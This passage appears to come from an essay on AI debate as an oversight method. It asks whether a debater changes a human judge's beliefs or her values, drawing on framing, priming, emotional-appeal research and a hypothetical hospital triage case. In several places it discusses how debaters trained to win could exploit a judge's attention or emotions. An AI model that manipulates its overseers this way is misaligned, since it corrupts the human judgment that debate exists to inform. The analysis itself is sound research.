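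A hospital could roughly apply the standard by having a third person review the debate with the judge before her vote becomes final. The reviewer would tell her that educated families win most of the appeals, correct the count of survivors and ask whether she had thought about equal treatment, and she could then vote again. The reviewer couldn't raise facts that nobody in the room knew, and by choosing which omissions to mention, could steer the judge as easily as a debater could. The judge might also refuse to admit that she holds a prejudice.

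How carefully people think when they hear such appeals also matters. In the Turkish experiment, the sanctity message had more effect on people with low or moderate scores for actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to look for evidence against one's own views. The analysis was exploratory, so the result is only suggestive, but some of those readers might not have kept their new opinions after reviewing them.

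A verdict can pass the review and still be a bad one. For example, a judge might give equal treatment no weight and instead give 0.4 to priority for people who pay the most tax. The debater tells her truthfully that the system underrates patients with thin medical records, who tend to be poor. This was the original judge's main reason to reject the system, but for this judge it is a reason to approve it, so her *b* for the new value is +0.6 and her score is +0.42. Nobody has misled her or left anything out, and she has thought about her preference for rich patients and stands by it.

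Williams would have let us call her callous or unjust. But if nothing she cares about could lead her to support equal treatment, then on his view she has no reason to vote for it, and many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject his view. Whoever is right about reasons, poor patients will wait longer because of her vote. The standard concerns only fairness to the judge, but the hospital wanted a good decision, and a developer training on her verdicts would reward arguments for treating the poor worse. An opponent that tried to persuade her that poor patients matter as much as rich ones would be trying to change her values. If it failed, it would lose to a debater that had treated her entirely fairly.

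## Does making a value more prominent count as changing it?

A debater can also win by getting the judge to focus on one of her values, as when the triage judge votes thinking only about how many lives are saved. Political scientists and psychologists study this as framing, which means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out.

The standard example is a hate group that wants to hold a rally. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people in a survey whether they would allow one. When the question first mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% were in favor, but when it first mentioned the risk of violence, only 45% were. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so both groups should have held much the same values. The gap implies that at least about two in five of them would have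 answered differently if they had heard the other version.

A few words in a survey question are unlikely to make anyone care more about freedom or less about safety. They may have changed some factual beliefs, since a person who hears that a rally could turn violent may come to expect a fight. But most adults already know that such rallies can turn violent and that banning them restricts speech. Much of the difference in answers probably came from which of these facts people had in mind when they answered.

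Druckman (2001) distinguished frames like these, which emphasize different considerations, from frames that describe the same fact in two ways, as when the doctor quotes a death rate instead of a survival rate. A patient who responds differently to the two rates is making a mistake, because both describe the same fact. But free speech and violence are both relevant to the rally, so a person who changes their answer after hearing about one of them has not necessarily made a mistake.

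### Reminding, crowding out and reweighting

To tell whether a debater changed the triage judge's values, we need to distinguish a value's salience from its considered weight, since a debater can affect either one. Salience is how prominent the value is in her mind as she decides. Considered weight is how much she would count it if she had all her relevant values in view and time to think.

The debater might remind the judge of a value she already held, such as a fair span of life. She would then consider more of her own values, and her verdict would probably reflect them better.

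Now suppose the debater talks about deaths in waiting rooms so often and so vividly that the judge stops thinking about equal treatment. If asked, she would say that equality matters as much to her as it did that morning, but it plays no part in her vote. The debater has exploited her existing values by using one to distract her temporarily from another, much as a misleading omission hides a fact.

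Finally, the debater might persuade her, while she is considering both values, that lives deserve a weight of 0.5 and equality only 0.3. This would change her values, because it would change her considered weights. She would vote the same way after this argument as after the vivid stories, and the debater would earn the same reward.

Priming is a related effect, in which earlier exposure to a subject makes it count for more in a later judgment. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder (1987), in *News That Matters*, had people watch edited television newscasts. Those who saw more coverage of a problem relied more on the president's handling of it when they rated his overall performance. A debater that opens with a death in a waiting room could similarly affect how the judge evaluates the rest of the debate.

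Framing would be hard to tell from priming if it worked only by making some ideas come to mind faster. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) tested whether it does in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*. In their first experiment, people were more tolerant of a Ku Klux Klan rally after seeing a news report that presented it as a matter of free speech than after seeing one about public order. In a second experiment, they also timed how quickly people recognized words connected with each value. The frames didn't affect these times, but changed how important people thought each value was to the dispute.

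People had therefore formed some view of what the dispute was mainly about, but that differs from a considered judgment of how much a value matters. Someone can think public order is the main issue at one rally without thinking it matters more than free speech in general. Later studies by Nelson and Oxley and by Slothuus compared these changes in the importance people gave to values with changes in belief.

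A frame can also change a verdict without favoring one value over another. *Value Poaching* (Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues) tested 503 people on a controversy over extreme anti-immigrant speech in which both sides appealed to free expression and democracy. The frames influenced whether people thought permitting or banning the speech upheld those values, which in turn affected how much speech they would tolerate. In the triage formula, this is mostly a change in *b*, the judge's estimate of how well an option serves a value. Some of it may be redefinition, if people came to understand free expression differently.

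### What stays fixed when attention moves

Economists usually assume that a person's fundamental preferences never change and that people choose differently only when they get new information. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) proposed a model in which preferences can also change when a person starts to focus on different properties of the options. They call the properties that currently matter to the person the "motivational state." The "weighing relation," a ranking of combinations of properties, stays fixed.

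They illustrated this with cakes. Suppose someone thinks the best cake is sweet and healthy, the next best is healthy but not sweet, the third is sweet but not healthy, and the worst is neither. When she considers both properties, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet one. She has learned nothing new about either cake, and she still ranks the four combinations the same way.

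Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, developed a version with numbers. The person adds up how good an option is on each dimension that is salient to her and ignores the rest:

u_S(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), adding over the dimensions *j* in *S*

Here *S* is the set of salient dimensions, xⱼ is where option *x* lies on dimension *j*, and vⱼ is the value the person gives to that position. Dietrich and List proved that, if at least three dimensions can affect a person's preferences, continuous preferences take this form when they satisfy two conditions. First, the person is indifferent between options that are the same on every salient dimension. Second, roughly, making another dimension salient can change her preference between two options only if they differ on that dimension.

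The triage judge has three values, which contribute +0.20 for lives saved, −0.24 for equal treatment and −0.02 for families' say. If she considers all three, the score is −0.06 and she rejects the system. If she forgets about families, the score is −0.04 and she still rejects the system. But if she forgets about equal treatment, the score rises to +0.18, and if she thinks only about lives, it is +0.20. A debater can therefore reverse her verdict without changing any of her weights or beliefs, as long as she doesn't think about equal treatment. An opponent may be able to undo this by mentioning equal treatment.

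Dietrich and List also distinguished the properties that motivate a person from those that ought to. A critic might object to how the judge ranks combinations of properties, or to which properties she attends to. If she has forgotten about equal treatment, the fault is in her attention. Dietrich and List's example of a recovering alcoholic shows why attention matters. He stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine would become salient inside and he would want to drink. He has good reason to avoid this influence, even though it would not change how he ranks combinations of properties.

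In the model, attending to one property can also keep a person from attending to another. Dietrich and List cite the social researcher Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and voluntary blood donation, which suggested that people who focus on payment may stop thinking about the benefit to others. If a judge could never consider lives and equality together, none of her choices could show how she ranked them, so the model would not determine whether she put lives above equality. Most judges can presumably consider both if asked, so this problem should be rare.

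A bigger problem is that the model can treat deep changes in a person as changes in attention. Dietrich and List applied it to the prisoners' dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. They assumed that all players prefer the outcome with the larger total, counting only the payoffs that are salient to them. A player who attends only to her own payoff always prefers to defect. A player who attends to both payoffs always prefers to cooperate, since this raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the other defects.

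Most people would call the first player selfish and say that the two players have different values, but in the model they have the same weighing relation and differ only in what they notice. The 2011 paper begins with a man who gives up his racism after bonding with a neighbor of another race, and a businessman who devotes himself to charity after surviving a plane crash. If these people's values haven't changed, hardly anything a debater does could change a judge's values.

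So a fixed weighing relation isn't enough to show that a person's values are unchanged. It also matters how long the shift in attention lasts and whether a reminder can reverse it. The person thinking only about sweetness may choose the healthy cake as soon as a friend mentions her health, but reminding the former racist of his neighbor's race probably wouldn't bring his racism back.

### When people hear both frames

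In the rally example, each person heard one consideration first, without an argument from the other side. Sniderman and Theriault thought this made people look easier to sway than they are, because in politics each side contests the other's framing. So they also asked versions of the question that mentioned both free speech and violence. The effect of each frame largely disappeared, and people tended to choose the position that fit their own principles. The researchers found a similar pattern when a question about government spending on the poor mentioned both a better chance for poor people to get ahead and the prospect of higher taxes.

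The most useful measure is how closely people's answers follow the values they reported beforehand. The average answer doesn't measure this, because two frames may cancel out on average even if they pulled many people away from their own priorities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that before a debate on the rally, 50 judges put freedom above order and another 50 put order first. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a judge's earlier priority and her verdict, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

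| What the judges hear | Freedom-first judges who allow the rally | Order-first judges who allow it | Total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, and they follow their own priorities | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only the case for free speech | 48 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 85% | 0.31 |
| Both sides, and they are left confused | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Both sides, but the case for free speech is stronger | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 0.61 |

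The debate that confused judges produced the same total as the one in which they followed their own priorities, and only the correlation distinguishes them. But the correlation doesn't show the problem in the last row, where a stronger case moved both groups in the same direction, so researchers need to look at both the total and the correlation.

They also need to know whether the facts changed. If a debate proved that the rally would be peaceful, nearly everyone might allow it, whether they put freedom or order first. The correlation between judges' priorities and their verdicts would then fall even though nobody had neglected a value. The measure works best when all the judges have the same evidence and the debaters differ only in what they emphasize.

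Dennis Chong and James Druckman, whose review of framing research supplied the expectancy-value formula, tested competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They gave students and other adults arguments about a proposal to control urban growth or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Participants read one argument, several on the same side, or arguments from both sides, while a control group read none.

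Before the main experiments, the researchers had other people rate how persuasive the arguments were. For the urban growth proposal, the strong frames were that it would preserve open space (for) and that it would raise housing costs (against). The weak frames were that denser development would build a sense of community (for) and that ordinary voters didn't know enough to decide (against).

Strong frames changed opinions, and weak ones generally did not, even when repeated. When two strong frames opposed each other, their effects tended to cancel out, leaving average opinion near the control group's. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, and sometimes the weak frame backfired and pushed people further toward the other side. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition alters framing effects without eliminating them, and that a frame's quality matters more than how often people hear it.

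"Quality" here means only that people found the frame persuasive. In their review, Chong and Druckman warned that a strong frame need not be a good argument and may rest on exaggeration or prejudice. But some frames are strong because they raise the consideration that matters most. If the rally's organizers had attacked people at their last three rallies, an argument about safety should outweigh one about the town's reputation.

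These experiments suggest that a two-sided debate can restore a judge's own priorities if she has some to begin with and both sides make comparably strong appeals. Two equally able AI debaters won't always make equally strong appeals, because one side may have more vivid material. An opponent with only a weak appeal may even do worse than one that says nothing. The weaker side might do better by asking the judge to consider how each option serves all of her values.

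Survey respondents and the people who read short arguments also had less time to reconsider than a judge would have over several rounds of debate. Debaters trained to win could use that time to search for stronger appeals than the researchers wrote. So we can't tell from these experiments how often such debaters would leave judges with their own priorities.

### Is reweighting a normal part of deliberation?

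People who deliberate often argue about which considerations matter most in a case. One person says a rally is really about free speech, and another says it is really about the safety of the neighborhood. If a listener decides that one of them is right, nobody would call that an attack on her values. On this view, framing gives people considerations, which they then weigh for themselves. Druckman concluded from a review of the evidence that people mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

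A value can also deserve different weights in different cases. The triage judge may think that equal treatment matters a great deal in an emergency room but hardly at all in allocating hospital parking, even if the parking rules are completely unequal. If a debater persuades her that the order in which patients with sprained ankles see a doctor is more like parking, she will give equality less weight for those patients, but she may be applying the same view of equality she has always held.

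The opposing view is that reweighting a judge's values changes them. If the judge leaves the debate giving less weight to equality in every triage case, poor patients will wait longer whether or not anyone calls this a change in her values. Most disagreements about values are disagreements about weight, since nearly everyone cares to some degree about both saving lives and equality. A definition of value change that left out weight would miss most of what people mean when they say someone's values have changed.

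Dietrich and List presented their model as a way to explain both the changes that come from deliberation and what the political scientist William Riker called heresthetics, the art of manipulating voters by getting them to see an issue in terms of different dimensions. The model can represent both because each changes what is salient, but we can't use it to determine which one has occurred.

Giving a value more or less weight can amount to changing it, but not every shift in emphasis does. The survey respondents who heard about violence first probably did not come to value order more, and many would presumably have answered differently if the interviewer had then mentioned free speech. But a judge's values have changed if she has thought about equality, remembers why it mattered to her and still gives it less weight than before. This is true even if she changed her mind through ordinary deliberation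 and is glad she did.

### A test using delay and reminders

Researchers could test whether a debater has changed a judge's considered weights by checking whether the new weights persist after a delay and a reminder of the values she neglected. Before the debate, they would show the triage judge a list of all the relevant values and ask her to weigh them on different days and in different ways. Two weeks after the debate, they would show her the same list, briefly restate each side's best arguments, and ask for her weights and verdict again.

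The first list has to be as complete as the second. Otherwise, a value the judge had always held but never connected with triage would look new when it appeared on the second list.

| Later result, with every value in view | What the debate probably did |
|---|---|
| Her earlier weights, and she now rejects the system | Made one value crowd out the others for a while |
| Her earlier weights, but she still supports the system | Changed a factual belief or reminded her of a value |
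| New weights, outside her normal range | Changed her values |

Suppose the weight a judge gives to equal treatment usually varies between 0.33 and 0.47. If it is 0.2 right after the debate but back at 0.4 two weeks later, her values haven't changed in any lasting way. If it is still 0.2 two weeks later, even after she is reminded why equality matters to her, they probably have. This test could also fail to detect a redefinition of "equal treatment", so researchers would have to ask what she takes the term to mean.

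Some evidence suggests that framing effects often fade. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman showed people competing messages days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. Those who evaluated the messages more carefully as they read them kept more of their first opinion. A shift in how a judge weighs their values may therefore last longer if the judge thinks hard about each speech.

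A change in a value's weight can also last for reasons unrelated to the debaters' arguments. In Simon and colleagues' experiment on job offers, deciding alone shifted some weights for at least a week. Researchers would therefore need a comparison group of judges who decided the same case after reading a neutral summary. They could also avoid asking for a public verdict before the second test, since a judge who has defended her vote to others may not want to take it back.

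Even the reminder can influence the judge. A reviewer who describes equal treatment with a moving story and lives saved with a statistic has framed the issue again, so the descriptions should be similar in length and style, and different judges should see them in different orders. During the delay, the judge may forget a good argument as easily as a vivid image, so the reviewer should restate the arguments as well as the names of the values.

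A new weight that survives all this may still leave her worse off. If a debater shamed her into caring less about poor patients, she might care less about them for years, however often someone reminded her of them.

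## Are emotional appeals reasons or ways around reason?

A debater that shames a judge out of caring about poor patients changes her values through an emotion. Advocates also use pity, fear and anger, and few people think every such appeal is unfair. If the triage judge heard about the father of two who died in the waiting room and felt nothing, we might think she had missed something. Philosophers disagree about what she would have missed because they disagree about what emotions are.

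### Two views of emotion

On one view, an emotion is a way of recognizing that something matters. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defined fear as pain or agitation at the thought of a coming harm, and pity as pain at a serious harm to someone who doesn't deserve it. A speaker can therefore calm a frightened audience by showing that the harm is far off. Martha Nussbaum went further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are judgments of value. On her account, her grief when her mother died was partly the judgment that someone enormously important to her life was gone. If she is right, a judge who fears a real danger has recognized a reason to avoid it.

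One difficulty is that people can fear flying while believing it is safe. Nussbaum answers that people sometimes hold contradictory judgments. Other philosophers, such as Christine Tappolet, compare emotions to perceptions, since a stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Michael Brady objected that we can ask people for their reasons for being afraid but not for seeing red. He thought emotions are useful mainly because they make us look for reasons. On his view, a judge moved by the father's death should go on to ask how often nurses miss heart attacks, because she can't learn that from her pity.

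The opposing view is that emotions replace the weighing of reasons. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compared empathy to a spotlight, which shows us the people it falls on and leaves everyone else in the dark. Daniel Batson and colleagues found support for this view in a 1995 experiment, in which they told people about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Aristotle raised a similar worry near the start of the *Rhetoric*, where he compared stirring up a juror's anger or pity to bending a ruler before using it.

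A single emotion can both inform a judge's reasoning and bypass it. Pity for the father may help the judge recognize a real loss and also stop her from thinking about patients nobody has described to her. So we need a way to assess particular appeals.

### Relevance, weight and fit

In *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992), Douglas Walton held that an appeal to pity or fear can be a reasonable argument, and can even decide an issue when other evidence is inconclusive. He considered such an appeal fallacious when it is irrelevant to the question or when the speaker gives it more weight than it can support, often to hide a lack of evidence.

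Relevance depends on which part of the question the appeal addresses. Pity for the father is relevant to how much the hospital should care about spotting heart attacks quickly, but not to whether the AI system spots them faster than the nurses do. A debater who uses the story to suggest that it does, without evidence, commits Walton's fallacy. It is harder to say how much weight the story justifies, because Walton's account gives no way to measure this.

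In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson offered a way to assess the emotion itself. They said an emotion is fitting if it presents its object accurately, and they distinguished its shape (what kind of emotion it is) from its size (how strong it is). Fear has the right shape if its object is dangerous, and the right size if it is as strong as the danger warrants. A judge who is terrified of a one-in-a-million software failure feels the right kind of emotion, but far too strongly.

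D'Arms and Jacobson warned against confusing whether an emotion fits its object with whether it is good to feel. A cruel joke can be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. A nurse's fear during an emergency may fit the danger even though it makes her hands shake, while an exaggerated fear of heart attacks might save lives by getting people to the hospital sooner. A debater therefore can't justify frightening the judge by arguing that the fear led to a good verdict, and an opponent can't show that the fear is misplaced by pointing out that it is unpleasant.

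How much fear is warranted is partly a factual question, because it depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. How much anger an unequal wait deserves is harder to judge, because it depends on how much equality matters, which may be the point in dispute. But even without knowing the right amount, we can check whether people respond consistently to similar harms.

### Do feelings grow with the harm?

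Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known test in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people. Half the participants first read that people usually react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

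| What the letter described | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Millions of people | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Small and colleagues pointed out that no one knows the correct amount to give, so the experiment can't show whether people gave too much to her or too little to the others. If the gifts reflect sympathy, at least one of the two reactions was too strong or too weak.

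However, the gifts may not reflect sympathy very well. People who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, but their feelings correlated more strongly with what they gave (0.55, compared with between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other three groups). Perhaps Rokia's story led people to rely more on their feelings without making those feelings much stronger. Any mistake they made would then be the one Walton described, giving an emotion too much weight. This explanation is tentative because each group had only about thirty people.

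Donors may also be responding to the information in a story. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to rule this out. They asked people to help Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family and told them, without saying which family, either that the charity had already chosen it or that it would choose later. People gave more when the charity had already chosen, although they knew nothing more about the family's needs.

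Later evidence casts doubt on the whole effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2024 replication of the Rokia study by Maier and colleagues as failed, with an estimated effect of zero. The psychologist Gilad Feldman noted in a peer review that an earlier meta-analysis of 41 results had found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, and that correcting for unpublished results reduced it to 0.002. The 2024 replication isn't conclusive, because it used hypothetical donations while the original used real money. But it would be unwise to assume that every named patient will overwhelm a judge.

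The failed replication also doesn't show that people feel the right amount of sympathy. If they would give the same amount to one girl as to millions of people, their sympathy may not depend on how many people need help. Or they may reason that a few dollars will do about as much good either way. We can't tell which explanation is right from donations alone.

The evidence that fear persuades people is stronger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and compared messages designed to frighten people with milder messages or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. That would put a typical person who received one at about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they described the harm as severe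 and the audience as vulnerable to it, and when they told people they could do something about it.

People should fear severe and likely harms more, so we would expect these results if fear responds to reasons. But the messages could have exaggerated the danger, and a fear that matches an exaggerated description is too large. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, so some of the persuasion may have come from what people learned about the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired overall, but individual appeals can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps the pictures frightened parents, who then connected their fear with the vaccine instead of the disease.

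### When an AI makes the appeal

In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) compared emotional and factual appeals in conversations with an AI model. In one version, the model asked people to consider refugees' fear, loss and uncertainty. In another, it led them through a role-play in which they had to leave home and cross a border. A third version corrected misconceptions with facts, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

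Among 554 people in Britain, the role-play raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 percentage points more than the control conversation did. The conversation about refugees' feelings raised it by 3.6 points, and the factual corrections made no significant difference. Among 250 people in Kenya, the role-play again had the largest effect, at 12.6 points, but the corrections raised support by 6.9 points and the conversation about feelings by 5.6. In a separate British experiment, none of the effects was statistically significant after two weeks, though the study may have been too small to detect a lasting one.

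People's impressions of refugees, such as how warm and trustworthy they seemed, didn't change in either country. That might mean the role-play led people to give more weight to compassion or a sense of responsibility. It might also have taught them what fleeing a country is like, which would give them a better reason to help. Bashardoust and colleagues didn't measure people's values separately, so their results fit both explanations.

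Emotional language can also make bad arguments harder to recognize. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), researchers had AI models add imagery, stories and loaded words to arguments. Readers found nearly all the rewritten versions more emotional, and the added emotion made them worse at detecting fallacies. The faulty logic was unchanged, so emotion did get around reason, at least in part.

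People may also be less guarded when an AI tells a sad story. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes experiments in which a human or an AI fundraiser told the story of a fictional sick girl, in the first or third person. The researchers suggest that a first-person account from an AI feels intimate without arousing the suspicion that a human fundraiser would. An AI debater that speaks in a dead patient's voice might have the same advantage, although a judge who knows it is trying to win has more reason to be suspicious than a donor does.

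### When an AI is the judge

If an AI judge standing in for a person responds to emotion differently than that person would, training will reward different appeals. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested for such differences using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their minds. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight AI models played the original poster and said whether each reply had changed their view.

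Purely emotional replies had persuaded 41.67% of the human posters but persuaded the models only 24.34% of the time on average. Only about 60 replies, or 1.0%, were purely emotional, so this comparison rests on few examples. The researchers chose equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, so 41.67% is below average even with people. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to the writer's experience or authority persuaded the models more often than they had persuaded people, at 49.08% versus 42.86%.

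If these patterns hold in debate, training against an AI judge would encourage debaters to cite a doctor's authority when they tell the father's story, rather than tell the story alone. People might then face appeals designed for a judge unlike them. Developers who tested the debaters only on AI judges could also underestimate how much a plain emotional appeal would sway people.

Being less sensitive to emotion doesn't make an AI judge more accurate. If pity for the father would help a person see what is at stake, a model that ignores the appeal may miss a good reason. Training the model to copy people's verdicts would make it more sensitive but also teach it to overreact wherever people do.

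In other tasks, models have been more sensitive to emotion than people have. *Outraged AI* (2025) studied decisions about whether to enforce fairness at a cost, and found that emotion influenced three of four models more than it influenced people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models, like people, rated someone's moral character more highly if they were a victim. The increase ranged from 0.5 points on a nine-point scale, which was close to the human result, to 1.9 points.

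Models also differ greatly. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, gave 16 models a choice based on the Rokia experiment. On average, they gave $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical victims, a difference of 0.223 standard deviations. But the difference ranged from 1.56 standard deviations in favor of the identified victim for Kimi K2.5 to 0.85 in favor of the statistical victims for GPT-5.2. Replacing one AI judge with another could therefore reverse which kind of appeal a debater learns to make.

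The obvious remedies didn't work well. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the average difference from 0.15 to 0.41. Telling them about the effect left their gifts to identified victims unchanged and reduced their gifts to statistical victims, the opposite of what happened with the people in Pennsylvania. Asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar eliminated the difference. But giving that instruction to the judge of a debate about values is a decision about values. An AI judge that followed it in the triage debate would favor saving lives over equal treatment before either side had spoken.

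### A patient's story on each side

Suppose both debaters in the triage case tell a moving story. The debater in favor describes the father whose heart attack a nurse mistook for indigestion. The opponent describes a cleaner with almost no medical record, whom the system ranked as low priority during a trial. She died of an infection after six hours in the waiting room.

Both stories are true, and pity is a fitting response to both. Suppose also that the system would prevent twelve deaths a year like the father's and cause three like the cleaner's. A judge who has heard one story from each side may feel that the losses are about equal, when one is four times as large. An opponent's story can balance the emotions in a debate and still leave them out of proportion to the facts. (The judge needn't simply compare twelve with three, since she may think it worse that the three deaths fall on people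 the hospital already serves badly.)

Each debater could state how common its case is. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot passages in the news that are likely to bias readers, treats a personal story as a problem only when it crowds out the statistics. But adding statistics can also weaken a story's effect. In another experiment by Small and colleagues, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.43 when the letter also had statistics and $1.14 after statistics alone. The statistics may have corrected an excessive reaction or merely weakened an appropriate one.

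The stories could affect the judge's values in three ways. First, they could inform her about a value she already holds. She may have thought of unequal waits as a matter of minutes until she heard that nobody checked on the cleaner for six hours. If that is typical of what happens to patients the system ranks low, she has learned how badly the system would serve equal treatment. Her estimate might fall from −0.6 to −0.8, which would lower the system's score from −0.06 to −0.14. Her pity has helped her understand why equal treatment matters, without changing the weight she gives it or any other value.

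The father's story could instead inflate an existing value. The judge already knew how often such deaths happen. Suppose the story only changes her weights, to 0.5 for lives saved and 0.3 for equal treatment, and this is enough for her to accept the system. This is inflation if his death doesn't support the extra weight. But if she previously treated deaths as mere numbers, the story corrected a weight that was too low. Asking her about patients whose deaths nobody has described could help distinguish the two cases. If she gives their lives the same added weight, she may have come to appreciate how much is lost when someone dies. If she gives it only to patients like the father, the story has probably distorted her judgment.

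A story could also give the judge a new value. Suppose a good trial has raised the system's score to +0.06, and the opponent then quotes the cleaner's daughter, who is angry that no person ever decided her mother could wait. The judge had never thought about this, but she now values having a person make such decisions for its own sake. If she gives this value a weight of 0.1 and thinks the system defeats it completely, the score falls to −0.046 and she rejects the system.

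The judge's anger is warranted only if there is something wrong with letting a machine decide who waits. She can't settle that by counting deaths, but she can check what she is angry about by imagining that the system had ranked the cleaner correctly and the cleaner had lived. If the judge would still object, she has probably acquired a new value. If she would not, she was angry about the death. She had already counted that death under lives saved and equal treatment, and the daughter's words have led her to count it twice.

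## How can an experiment tell a changed belief from a changed value?

We can ask the judge whether she would still object if the cleaner had lived, but this works only if she knows the answer. In most persuasion experiments, researchers only record people's opinions of a proposal before and after showing them an argument. The difference measures how much the argument changed their opinions, but not whether it did so by changing their beliefs or their values. So it can't by itself support some experimenters' claim that chatbots have changed people's moral values.

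Suppose the triage judge rates the system from 0 to 100, where 0 is a score of −1, 50 is undecided, and 100 is a score of +1. She starts at 47. If a debater's evidence raises her estimate of the lives saved from 0.5 to 0.8, she ends at 53. If the debater instead persuades her to give lives a weight of 0.5 and equality a weight of 0.3, she ends at 52.5. Few experiments could reliably detect that half-point difference, yet her values changed only in the second case.

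Asking people for their opinion repeatedly can show when it changed, but not why. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, after every message from an AI model arguing with them. About half the people hardly changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partly back. For one claim, the researchers also asked 76 people about related beliefs before and after the conversation. Their answers help show which beliefs changed, but a researcher would need separate questions about values to tell whether values had changed too.

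### Studies that measured importance and belief

Political scientists have tried to separate changes in belief from changes in value in research on framing. In experiments published in 1999, Thomas Nelson and Zoe Oxley measured how important people thought each of their beliefs was to an issue separately from what they believed. They found that framing changed opinions partly by changing how important people thought those beliefs were. Nelson and a different coauthor later argued that a message that changes beliefs by supplying new information is ordinary persuasion and shouldn't count as framing.

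Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, replied that one news story can affect two readers differently. A reader who already knew that a rally could turn violent may give the danger more weight, while a reader who had never thought of it learns something new. He tested this with 408 Danish students and a real government bill to reduce welfare benefits after six months. The students first gave their opinion of such cuts and answered questions about economic equality. Five to fourteen days later, each read one of three newspaper articles. One emphasized that the bill would get people into jobs, another that it would create poverty, and the third was about terrorism. Both welfare articles gave the same basic facts and briefly mentioned the other side's argument.

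Among students who read about terrorism, support for the bill averaged 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. One welfare article raised support and the other lowered it. The two groups of readers also differed in what they thought important and what they believed.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Jobs article | Poverty article |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 |
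| Importance of nobody living in poverty | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Importance of limiting the cost | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Belief that recipients are responsible for their situation | 0.46 | 0.39 |

When Slothuus statistically held the importance and belief measures constant, the gap in support shrank from 0.19 to 0.11, so importance and beliefs together seemed to account for about two-fifths of the effect.

Among students who knew the most about politics, the articles changed opinions only by changing how important the students thought each consideration was. Among those with moderate knowledge, the articles also changed opinions by changing beliefs, and they had little effect on those who knew the least. They influenced students with moderate views on equality in both ways, but had no significant effect on students at either extreme, whom Slothuus counted as having strong values. If debate works the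 same way, a judge who already knows the facts about triage may be influenced mainly by what the debaters emphasize.

However, the estimated effect was 0.10 among the 67 students with strong values and 0.20 among the 92 with weaker ones. With groups this small, the articles may have affected the first group without producing a significant result.

Slothuus's measures also don't correspond exactly to the weights and beliefs in the triage formula. He asked how important each consideration was in debating welfare benefits, so a higher rating could reflect how easily the consideration came to mind rather than how much weight the student would give it on reflection. One of his belief questions asked whether people receive welfare because they lack "proper moral standards," which is partly a condemnation. He measured importance and beliefs only after the students had read the articles, so he could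 show that the groups differed but not how any student had changed.

Jerit, in *How Predictive Appeals Affect Policy Opinions*, studied claims about what a policy would do. She noted that the "weight" in an expectancy-value formula can mean how much an outcome matters to someone or how likely they think it is. In the triage formula, the likelihood belongs in *b*. Jerit asked two national samples of Americans (1,154 and 1,000 people) about a proposal to let people invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Average support was 0.41 among people who read that they could end up with less retirement money, 0.53 among those who read that they could end up with more, and 0.45 among those who read neither.

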